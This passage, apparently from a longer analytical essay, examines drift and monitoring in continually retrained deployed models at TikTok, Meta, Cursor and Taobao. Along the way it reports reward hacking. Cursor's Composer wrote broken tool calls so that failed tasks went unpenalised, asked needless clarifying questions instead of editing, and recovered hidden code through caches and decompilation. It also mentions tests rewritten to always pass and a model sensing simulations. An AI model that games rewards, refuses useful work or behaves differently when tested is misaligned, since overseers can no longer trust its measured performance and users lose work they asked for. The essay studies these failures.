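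This requires knowing that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for detecting unannounced changes. The developer keeps a fixed set of items with human ratings, and the current judge regularly rescores them. Because the items never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In all 60 test runs with an unannounced change of judge version, the method identified the judge as the cause.

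### Did the gate release the March candidate?

One of the March candidate's three reward metrics fell, so the stated rule should have held it. But the candidate doesn't match any of the four holds that Wen and colleagues report.

| Candidates | Reward metrics compared with the deployed model | Stability metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 16 released | All three higher, according to the rule | Within bounds |
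| 3 held | Flat | At least one out of bounds |
| 1 held | Main reward lower | Not reported |
| March candidate (one of the 20) | Main reward 0.07 higher, random-video ratio 0.6 lower | No disturbance reported |

This update must have gone live. Its main reward rose, so it can't be the candidate held for a lower main reward, and its reward metrics were far from flat, so it can't be one of the three stability cases. Perhaps the gate allows a fall in the random-video ratio, an engineer made an exception, or the reported reasons are incomplete. An exception seems less likely, since Wen and colleagues say the gate continued to work "unmodified".

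If the March candidate was released, the return to normal differences does not prove that the random-video ratio recovered. Suppose the deployed model's ratio was 11.8 and the March candidate's was 11.2. The gate would then compare the next candidate with the March model. If that candidate also scored 11.2, the difference would be zero, even though the ratio was still 0.6 below its earlier value. Several small gains could have made up the loss later. Adding up the differences for every released candidate would show whether they did, but only approximately, because the test searches change each week.

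### How small changes add up

The same problem affects every metric that the gate compares only with the previous version, because the gate limits each weekly change but not the total change across weeks.

Suppose the rewriter's average output starts at 22.9 tokens, the average for the candidate trained with the length penalty, and each weekly release adds 0.4 tokens, a figure invented for this example. The table below shows the result if all the growth comes from more rewrites reaching the 30-token limit.

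| Releases | Average length | Change since the last release | Change since the start | Cut-off share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9 | – | – | 38% |
| 4 | 24.5 | +0.4 | +1.6 | 52% |
| 8 | 26.1 | +0.4 | +3.2 | 66% |
| 12 | 27.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | 80% |
| 16 | 29.3 | +0.4 | +6.4 | 94% |

A gate that allows weekly changes of up to one token in length and five percentage points in the share of rewrites cut off never raises an alarm, even though nearly every rewrite is cut off at the length limit by the end. An absolute ceiling of 26 tokens would stop the process at the eighth release, as would a rule allowing at most three tokens of growth since the start.

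The length penalty would do little to prevent this. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses 2.9% of its reward, so if the share of cut-off rewrites rose by 3.5 percentage points each week, the average reward would fall by only 0.1% a week. A candidate that gained slightly more than that in relevance would still count as an improvement.

Random changes would accumulate more slowly, because increases and decreases partly cancel. If each release changed the average length by about 0.4 tokens in a random direction, the typical total after 16 releases would be 1.6 tokens (0.4 × √16). A rise of 6.4 tokens requires something that increases the length most weeks. During the verbosity failure of TikTok's rewriter, the cause was the relevance model, which rewarded extra keywords.

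Other preference-trained models have also ended up with much longer outputs. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) compared versions of Llama-3-8B after three rounds of training. With one training method, replacing the usual type of reward model with another of the same size made replies 65% longer. The longer replies won 41.5% of comparisons against a reference model's answers, up from 38.6%, but after correcting for length, their win rate was 39.0%, down from 40.4%.

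Medical statisticians call the general problem *bio-creep*, a gradual decline that occurs when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 percentage points on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures swapped roles with each update.

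Any two such updates together lower both measures by 1.25 points, so 16 updates would lower both by 10 points, even though each version was acceptable compared with the one before it. In the simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved version consistently led to this decline. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

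TikTok's reward metrics have more protection than this, because the stated rule requires a gain on all three. They could still decline over time through measurement errors or, as in March, through a change in the reward itself. The stability metrics lack this protection because they may move in any direction within their bounds.

### Limits on changes or limits on levels

Whether TikTok's gate would miss the drift in the table depends on what its bounds apply to, which is unclear from the paper. The release rule requires the stability metrics to fall within "configured operating bounds", which sounds like limits on the values themselves, such as a maximum average length. But according to the caption of the five-month plot, the gate uses the differences between the candidate and the deployed model, and the discussion calls it a "paired-delta" gate. The gate therefore appears to limit weekly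 changes, though it could check both.

In the verbosity failure, a monitor detected that rewrites had been getting longer over several weeks, which is somewhat reassuring. But Wen and colleagues don't explain whether it used an absolute limit, a trend or an engineer's judgement. Their five-month plot shows only weekly differences, so slow growth would appear as a line slightly above zero. Plotting the average length of the deployed model's rewrites each week would make that growth much easier to see.

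The advice to check for both sudden and slow changes predates this system. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, set out tests for machine-learning systems at Google. It recommended tight limits on the difference from the previous version, to catch sudden drops, and looser limits on performance against a validation set, to catch slow decline over many versions.

Absolute limits are simple, but changes in what people search for can also affect whether a model meets them. In a week of unusually long queries, every version of the rewriter may produce longer rewrites, and a good candidate could fail the test. To avoid this, TikTok could keep the rewriter from the start of the period as a fixed anchor and run it on each week's test searches alongside the candidate and the deployed model. Longer queries would then affect all three, while growth caused by retraining would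 widen the gap between the anchor and the newer models. This would require a third set of rewrites for each test.

The anchor can't replace the weekly comparison. Feng and colleagues also simulated software that improved for 15 updates and then alternately got worse and better. A rule that compared every update only with the original version performed worst, because an update could undo much of the earlier progress and still be acceptable compared with the original.

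After a change like the March upgrade, which altered what counts as a good rewrite, TikTok might want a newer anchor. But if it just switched to the current model, later comparisons would miss all the drift so far. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "bridge test", which compares the new anchor with the old one on the same metric and the same kind of data before the switch. Each replacement still allows some further drift. If TikTok allowed two tokens of growth from each anchor and replaced the anchor twice, rewrites could grow by up to six tokens in total, regardless of how many candidates it released.

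## Meta's social chat models: fifteen versions and one failed release

TikTok's gate tests each candidate on logged searches. Meta also tests each new version of its chat characters on live users for a week, and the results can conflict with those from offline tests. In November 2024, the version with the highest offline score of any release did not increase use of the product.

People talk to these characters for company, role-play or entertainment. Nie and colleagues document 15 versions, V1 to V15, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards, three to six weeks apart.

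In each cycle, Meta trains a reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. Several chat models then answer logged prompts, and the best-scoring replies become training examples for the next version. A final stage of reinforcement learning raises the reward further. Meta also uses the reward model to evaluate the new version by its *win rate*, which is how often its reply scores higher than the previous version's.

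The live test measures engagement breadth and depth. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days in the week on which a user was active. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. Depth can rise just because less active users leave. If ten users send 10 messages each and ten others send 2 each, the average is 6. A new version that drives away the second group raises the average to 10, although the total falls from 120 messages to 100. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures should be read together, but neither measures whether the extra use benefited people.

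### Eight releases after the launch

The table gives the change in engagement from the previous version, with approximate 95% margins. It also gives the reward model's win rates on conversations from the public ("user") and from Meta's staff and contractors ("internal").

| Version | Release | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Win rate, user (%) | Win rate, internal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 19 Aug 2024 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
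| V9 | 11 Sept | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | 30 Sept | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | 25 Oct | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | 25 Nov | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | 5 Jan 2025 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14 | 14 Feb | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | 25 Mar | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

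Nie and colleagues report gains on both measures for seven of the eight releases. Their own figures show six, because V8's breadth and V12's depth fell. V8's decline is well within its margin of error. Four releases (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had gains on both measures that were larger than the margins of error.

If all the effects had lasted and compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74%. No test checked this. Each test compared a version only with its predecessor and ran for only a week, and some of the extra use that week may have come from novelty. Testing V15 against an unchanged V8 would have measured the total directly.

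### How V12 failed

The reward model scored V12's replies higher on 70.7% of user prompts but only 43.7% of internal prompts. With live users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

The fall in depth is weak evidence that V12 did harm. Its 95% interval runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, which only just excludes zero. Eight releases and two measures make 16 tests, and even if no version had a real effect, at least one test would show a decline this strong about a third of the time.

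V12's lack of improvement is much clearer. The breadth result rules out a gain of more than about half a percent, whereas V11 and V14 gained 4.5% and 8.8% despite slightly lower win rates on user prompts. V12 failed mainly in that the reward model predicted a large improvement and users showed none.

The reward model had overestimated improvements before. During development of V2 to V7, Meta also asked people to compare each version with the one before it. The new version's win rate was between 50.2% and 52.5% with human judges and between 53.6% and 57.6% with the reward model. Its average lead over an even split was 1.3 points with human judges and 6.3 points with the reward model. Noise in individual human choices explains part of that difference, since it pulls win rates towards 50%. Meta made these human comparisons only before the launch, so V12 reached users without one.

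### What disagreement between reward models reveals

A reward model's score for a reply combines the reply's real quality with the model's own error. For two reward models,

$$r_1=q+e_1,\qquad r_2=q+e_2$$

where $q$ is quality and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors. Suppose that quality and errors vary equally and independently from reply to reply. A reply that scores 2 points above average on $r_1$ then has, on average, 1 point of extra quality and 1 point of lucky error. The second reward model, which makes different errors, gives it only the 1 point for quality. The difference between the two scores estimates how much of the first one is error.

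Training against $r_1$ makes all such replies more probable, whether their scores reflect quality or an error in $r_1$. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. A second reward model that was not used in training can reveal this, because its score stops rising when quality does.

V12's internal win rate against V11 fell to 43.7%, so its replies were worse by that measure. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted V12 to the user conversations behind the reward model and pushed it towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably.

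The paper describes the two figures inconsistently. The main text presents them as win rates on two sets of conversations, but the plot's caption attributes them to two reward models, one trained on each kind of traffic. A single accurate reward model could give both figures if V12 had become better at one kind of conversation and worse at the other. But then users should have liked V12, because their conversations were the kind that had supposedly improved. The live test is therefore evidence against the reward model's judgement of user conversations under either description.

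Meta had another check on the reward model used in training, but it gave no useful warning about V12. The check was a *pairwise* reward model, which compares two replies and picks one, whereas the *pointwise* model used in training scores each reply alone. The pairwise model favored V12 on 66.8% of user prompts, only 3.9 points below the pointwise model. The gap was larger for V15 (6.6 points), and that version did no harm.

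The likely reason is that both models started from Llama 3.1 70B and were trained on the same annotators' choices. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are identical in the example above, both reward models give 2 points to a reply that deserves 1, and the gap disappears. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averages of $n$ reward models. If their errors are unbiased, training against the average approaches the best achievable result at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. A shared bias remains in the average however many models there are, and models built from the same base may well share one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that using different starting models or random seeds does not guarantee different errors. Disagreement between reward models is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is evidence that there is none.

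### The 65% limit

After V12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally at 60%. It also treats a large gap between the user and internal figures as a warning.

The eight releases give this rule only modest support. Up to a user win rate of 68%, higher win rates mostly went with larger gains in breadth, from −0.4% for V8 to +8.8% for V14. V12 had the highest win rate but no gain in breadth. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but only one release shows the downturn. Even if win rates were unrelated to failure, the failed release would have the highest win rate one time in eight.

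A limit of 65% would also have blocked V11 and V14, two of the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 complied with the rule, which Meta adopted before V14, but V14's pointwise win rate on user prompts was 68.1%. Perhaps Meta applied the rule to the pairwise model, where V14's win rate was 64.0%. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues put the limit at 70%, which V14 meets on both models.

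The gap between user and internal win rates separates V12 from the other releases more clearly. It was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other release, so any limit between those values would have stopped only V12. But that limit would also be based on a single failure, and on a measure chosen after that failure. Both numbers seem more useful as reasons to ask people to compare the replies than as automatic grounds for rejection. A win rate also depends on the current reward model and the previous version, which both change between releases, so 65% in November may not mean the same as 65% in February.

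### Reward models grow out of date

Meta collected annotators' choices in dated batches and kept adding them to the reward model's training data. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators about replies in logged conversations, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
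|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

On logged conversations, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 0.725 on its own batch to 0.572 on the next, less than four weeks later. On annotators' own chats with the characters, it fell from 0.608 to 0.503, no better than guessing. Adding the new batch to the training data restored accuracy on logged conversations to above 0.72 each time, and the newer reward models still performed well on the old batches.

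One cause is that the chat model's replies keep changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of an old model's replies generally can't produce the best reward model for a new one. A reward model is an approximation, and training makes it most accurate on replies that were common in its data. Once the chat model writes differently, the reward model's accuracy matters most on replies that were rare in that data.

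They propose giving each old comparison of replies A and B a new weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives the reply. If the new model is twice as likely to write each of the two replies, their comparison counts four times as much. The method needs no new human judgements, but its value is unclear from the experiments, and Meta's fresh batches are better supported. In one single-run test on text summaries, those from ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, and those from the full method won 71.7%. The full method also changes the reference model in the training penalty, and that change alone, with the old reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%.

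An outdated reward model may have contributed to V12's failure. The November batch closed a week before V12's release, so Meta may have trained V12 against the October reward model, whose accuracy on the November conversations was 0.557. Nie and colleagues don't say which reward model they used. They did test the effect of fresh prompts by training the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from older versions' traffic. In a live test, the model trained on the fresh prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

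### Tracking style in the data and in the replies

Meta also directly measures stylistic features of replies, such as length, lists, emojis and stock phrases like "I feel like...", and starts tracking new ones as the model changes.

Meta counts these features in the annotators' comparisons, because the reward model may learn to favour a feature that is more common in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones. It also counts them in the replies that the reward model accepts or rejects as training examples, which shows whether the model already favours them. Finally, it counts them in the chat model's output after each stage of training to see which stage introduced a new habit. Meta also drops comparisons in which the two replies differ too much in length or number of emojis.

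A small imbalance in the data can have a large effect on a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model preferred replies with lists 51% of the time. After its developers added list-heavy examples amounting to 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%.

However, the size of the imbalance is a poor guide to the damage. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one reply had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one reply had jargon. They then rewrote replies to add one feature at a time and compared people's choices with those of reward models. The choices differed on about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested jargon. The larger imbalance was therefore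 mostly a real preference for structure. Counting features in the training data can't separate a real preference from a learned error, which is a good reason to count them in the output as well and to have people read the replies.

Style features did not distinguish V12, which failed, from V11, which succeeded. Nie and colleagues write that emoji use spiked in both versions, but their appendix reports emoji in 15.9% of V11 replies and 16.7% of V12 replies, below V10's 20.2% and V1's 27.8%. The discrepancy may be because the plot and the appendix use different prompts. Both accounts show similar emoji use in V11 and V12, and average length was also almost the same, at 50.8 and 50.2 tokens. TikTok's verbosity failure showed the opposite pattern, with longer rewrites but healthy reward metrics, so style checks and reward metrics cannot replace each other.

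A style metric also has to measure the specific habit a model picks up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's general assistant to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than an otherwise identical version. It had also begun to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every turn, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive one in the training data. Average length changed by only 2%, and the live metric improved because users did leave more hearts, so neither measure revealed the habit. The developers found it by reading the replies.

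Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in thumbs-up ratings, which also cluster around friendly farewells, and compared it to the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT. After V12, they decided to use predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Removing a feature from the reward model's input does not necessarily stop it from becoming more common in replies. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding an emoji could not change a reply's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

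They attribute this to the earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to imitate the style of the text it is continuing, so emojis early in a conversation lead to more later. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

This explains why the replies contained emojis, but not fully why the number grew. If the prompts were about equally rich in emojis throughout, imitation alone would have kept the number roughly constant. Perhaps training strengthened the tendency to imitate. Or the reward model may have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which was still part of its input, and emojis increased as the wording became more cheerful. A second run on prompts without emojis would help distinguish these explanations, but Nie and colleagues don't report one.

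Whatever the cause, the result is a useful demonstration of how reward-neutral drift can arise, and only a separate count of emojis revealed it.

### Does the process correct itself?

Nie and colleagues describe their process as "self-correcting" because individual metrics that worsened returned to normal within a few versions. For example, false refusals, in which a character declines a harmless request, rose from 17% of internal test replies in V4 to 29% in V5. They then fell with every version, reaching 16.8% in V10, more than three months after V5.

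People made many of the corrections. When emoji use seemed excessive, Meta changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data. Some replies repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, so engineers altered the training loss and penalized long replies. These changes reduced such loops in live traffic by 57.8%. To curb stock phrases such as "OMG", engineers wrote a program that removes them from training examples and prompts. The characters also often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct this bias, and the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

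These problems disappeared after repairs, and nobody trained a parallel series of versions without the repairs, so the record can't show that any of the problems was only a one-off disturbance. Nie and colleagues make their claim on the condition that developers have good monitoring and effective solutions. With that condition, the claim describes a competent team more than a property of retraining, and it gives no reason to leave such a loop unattended.

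Retraining with fresh human judgements may still correct some over-optimisation by itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds with a small chat model, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. The most reliable method was to pool all the comparisons so far and restart the chat model from its original weights each round, which is close to what Meta does. When training continued from the latest weights instead, a chat model that had over-optimised in the first two rounds did not recover in the next two.

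The upward trend in engagement doesn't clearly show that the process works either, because Meta added new features along the way. V9 introduced images on request, and Nie and colleagues credit them with a 1.7% gain in breadth, which is V9's entire gain. In V10, characters began to offer images unprompted. Nie and colleagues link this feature, "alongside other improvements", to a 2.1% gain, which is again the version's entire gain. They also acknowledge that model updates don't account for all the growth in use since the launch.

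Some metrics declined for several releases. On a standard set of short programming tasks, the score fell from 70.0% for V8 to 59.2% for V12 and 55.8% for V14. The decline may not have been permanent, since the score had recovered before, from 54.8% for V5 to 65.2% for V6. Nie and colleagues describe no attempt to reverse it. Programming matters little to someone chatting with a fictional character, and neither the reward model nor the engagement metrics gave Meta much reason to fix it.

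## Updates every day or every few hours: Cursor and Taobao

Meta spaced its releases three to six weeks apart and tested each one live for a week. Cursor can replace its coding model Composer several times a day, which rules out a week-long test before each release. Composer is an *agent*, meaning it reads files, runs commands and edits code in a programmer's project until it finishes a task.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues point out that a simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Cursor's five-hour retraining loop, which they described in March 2026 as "real-time RL", therefore bases its rewards on how people respond to the current version in real sessions.

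### Why the data should come from the current version

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

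$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A model that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the average reward $J$, which the *policy gradient theorem* gives as

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model produces output $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward for that output. The formula weights each output's contribution to the update by its reward and averages over outputs from the model being trained.

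Old data don't meet this last condition. Suppose Tab used to show an unpopular suggestion half the time, and an update has cut that to 10%. The suggestion still appears half the time in the old records, so training on them again would push it down five times as hard as training on fresh records would. A developer can correct for this by giving each old record less weight, but the correction becomes unreliable for outputs that the old version rarely produced. Cursor collects fresh records instead. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step.

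Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same concern in simulated training, where a task can take so long that the model changes before the task ends. Cursor loads the new weights mid-task, so that at least the later part of the output comes from a recent version.

### What the live test of Composer measured

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't say how many releases separated the versions they compared.

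All three numbers could also improve if Composer attempted less. Suppose the old version edits code in 80 out of 100 requests and users keep 56 of those edits, or 70%. If a new version edits code in only 50 requests and users keep 40 of the edits, the share kept rises to 80%, but users get 16 fewer useful edits. The new version would probably also respond faster and annoy fewer people with bad code.

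Tab's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, so Tab dropped bad suggestions without losing good ones. We can't do the same calculation for Composer, because Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of edits in its test. That number matters because one of Composer's reward hacks was to make fewer edits.

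### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, instructions in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward.

Ordinary training could produce this habit without any plan, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did it "deliberately". On a task that the model usually fails, valid tool calls lead to negative rewards, so training makes them less probable and other outputs more probable. Those outputs include broken calls, which training never discourages because those examples are missing from the data. On easier tasks, valid calls lead to positive rewards, so training makes them more probable and broken calls less probable.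 Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and a question contains no code that could be penalized. Tab also gets zero reward when it suggests nothing, but this does little harm because the programmer can just keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug loses time if it replies with an unnecessary question.

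Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so some extra caution was welcome. A better-balanced reward would have stopped the shift towards questions once the remaining edits were safe enough to be worth making. But a quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues write that, without intervention, editing rates "decrease precipitously". They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behaviour, though they publish neither the old formula nor the new one. The share of responses containing an edit served as a stability metric, much as output length did in TikTok's verbosity failure.

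### Which hacks would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

For this to work, users have to notice the harm and react in a way that the logs record, and the reward has to count that reaction against the model. Broken tool calls probably did annoy users, but Cursor was discarding those examples. The questions were harder for users to recognize as a fault, because a single question looks reasonable and nobody can see from their own sessions that Composer is asking more questions than it did last month. Jackson and colleagues condition their argument on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want", and in both cases it didn't.

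Some harm might never produce a complaint. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two ways Cursor judges an agent's work. One is the "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. The other is a language model that reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction. A security hole, or a test that the agent rewrote so that it always passes, can go unnoticed for months, and such code would score well on both measures.

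Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes quiet hacks of this kind from simulated training, in tasks where the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a project. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. A user who only wanted the feature back might have been pleased. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. The Composer 2 report describes two other habits that researchers noticed during training, leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal. The researchers sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour.

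Still, real users offer some protection that simulations lack. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and tries out tricks there. Training on real sessions gives it no simulation to detect. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that live tests also catch output that an automated grader marks as correct but that feels worse to developers. Users therefore seem to protect well against quick, obvious harm but poorly against harm that is hidden or spread thinly over many sessions.

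The feedback may also come from only some of Cursor's users. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* mentions stored agent sessions that the company was allowed to train on, all from users with Privacy Mode off. If the live loop follows the same rule, a model behavior that mostly harms users with Privacy Mode on would produce little feedback.

### Taobao's daily updates

The shopping app Taobao suggests searches on its homepage before the user has typed anything. Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *AIGQ*, describe a language model that writes these suggestions from the user's profile and recent behaviour. A separate click model, which Taobao also uses to rank suggestions, predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, and this prediction supplies a main part of the reward. Taobao retrains both models every day:

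$$\phi_{T+1}\leftarrow\text{Train}(\phi_T,\mathcal D_T),\qquad \theta_{T+1}\leftarrow\text{RL}(\theta_T,\,r_{\phi_{T+1}})$$

The click model's weights $\phi$ are updated first, using the day's logs $\mathcal D_T$. The suggestion model's weights $\theta$ are then updated using rewards $r$ from the new click model.

Taobao's reward changes every day, whereas TikTok's changed once in five months, when TikTok upgraded its relevance model in March. A rise in Taobao's average reward could therefore mean that the suggestions have improved or that the new click model gives the same suggestions higher scores. The two models also influence each other, because the click model learns from clicks on the language model's suggestions.

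As safeguards, the reward limits the credit for a high predicted click rate, constrains the length of suggestions, and penalizes near-duplicates. It also measures word overlap with reference queries.

Xu and colleagues compared results with and without daily updates in a ten-day A/B test. They report that daily updates "consistently" improved the click-through rate and PVR, which they don't define but which seems to be the share of page views that show the model's suggestions. They plot the results but don't state the size of either effect. Their larger published gains, such as 10.31% more orders and 3.73% better seven-day retention, come from a separate 30-day test of the whole system, so they can't be attributed to daily updating.

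The ten-day result is reasonable evidence that fresh training helps in the short term, but it covers only ten updates, half as many as TikTok's record covers, and small losses could easily go unnoticed over that period. Loss of variety is an obvious one to check, because a single round of reinforcement learning had already reduced variety in offline tests. For the faster of Taobao's two models, the average number of product categories among the suggestions fell from 7.5 to 6.7, while exact matches with users' searches became about 50% more common. With a standard version of the training method, the number of categories fell to 4.7. If each daily update reduced variety by another 0.3%, the loss would be 3% after ten days and 42% after six months.

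Running the same test for longer would help only partly. A model without updates becomes outdated, so the daily version's lead could grow even while its suggestions were getting worse. A better control for a long test would be a model retrained from the original weights on the same recent logs. Both models would then be equally up to date, and a difference between them would show the effect of the long chain of updates.

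### What a shorter interval changes

A shorter interval leaves less data for each decision. The table shows this for a hypothetical product that has a million sessions a week and splits its traffic equally between each new version and the previous one. The last column gives the smallest change that a standard test would detect 80% of the time in an outcome that occurs in 10% of sessions.

| Interval | Releases in 30 days | Sessions per release | Smallest detectable change (percentage points) |
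|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.17 |
| One day | 30 | 143,000 | 0.44 |
| Five hours | 144 | 30,000 | 0.97 |
| Two hours | 360 | 12,000 | 1.54 |

A very large product can partly avoid this problem. Tab, for example, gets about 33 million requests even in two hours. But agent sessions are longer and fewer, and Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training signal as noisy enough to need large batches.

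With short intervals, successive versions may also serve different kinds of use. Every full week includes working days, nights and a weekend, but a version deployed for five hours may serve mostly European offices and the next one mostly American offices. The previous version's results therefore come from a different time of day, which makes a concurrent control more important.

Slow feedback arrives too late to affect the decision to release a version. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. If Cursor waits a day to check whether code is still in place, four newer versions may already have gone live, and if it waits a week, 33 may have. The late results are still useful if the logs record which version wrote each piece of code.

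Drift also becomes harder to see from one release to the next. Growth of 2% a week is only 0.06% per five-hour release, so a limit on the change per release would have to be extremely tight to catch it. With 144 releases a month, people can't easily read a sample of outputs before each one, and an automatic check that wrongly rejects 1% of good candidates would block a good release more than once a month.

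Cursor relies partly on automatic alerts, which Heule and Katz say are triggered when tool errors rise well above a baseline calculated separately for each tool and model. Such an alert could catch a sudden outbreak of broken tool calls, but it might miss a gradual increase if the baseline comes from recent data, since the baseline would rise too. Cursor's offline test suite, CursorBench, doesn't provide a fixed reference either, because the company refreshes it every few months to keep up with how developers work, and Cursor could release more than 400 updates in three months.

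A short interval speeds up repair, because once engineers have corrected a reward, a new version can go live the same day instead of the following week. But if they take three days to notice the fault, the model may already have gone through 14 updates with the faulty reward. They can either return to the last good version and lose three days of improvements, or keep the current weights and wait for training on the corrected reward to remove the behavior the model learned from the faulty one.

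Cursor's later accounts of its models don't show how stable the live loop has been over months. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 covers only simulated training, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), about a newer model that Cursor also offers, doesn't mention live user feedback in its account of training. The chain of live updates may also have been fairly short. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* appeared only a few months after the first Composer, and Composer 2 started from another company's open model, Kimi K2.5. Any quirks that live training had built into Composer 1.5's weights would not have carried over to Composer 2 unless they had also entered the training data.

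## Two unwanted habits in ChatGPT: sudden flattery in 2025 and slowly spreading goblins

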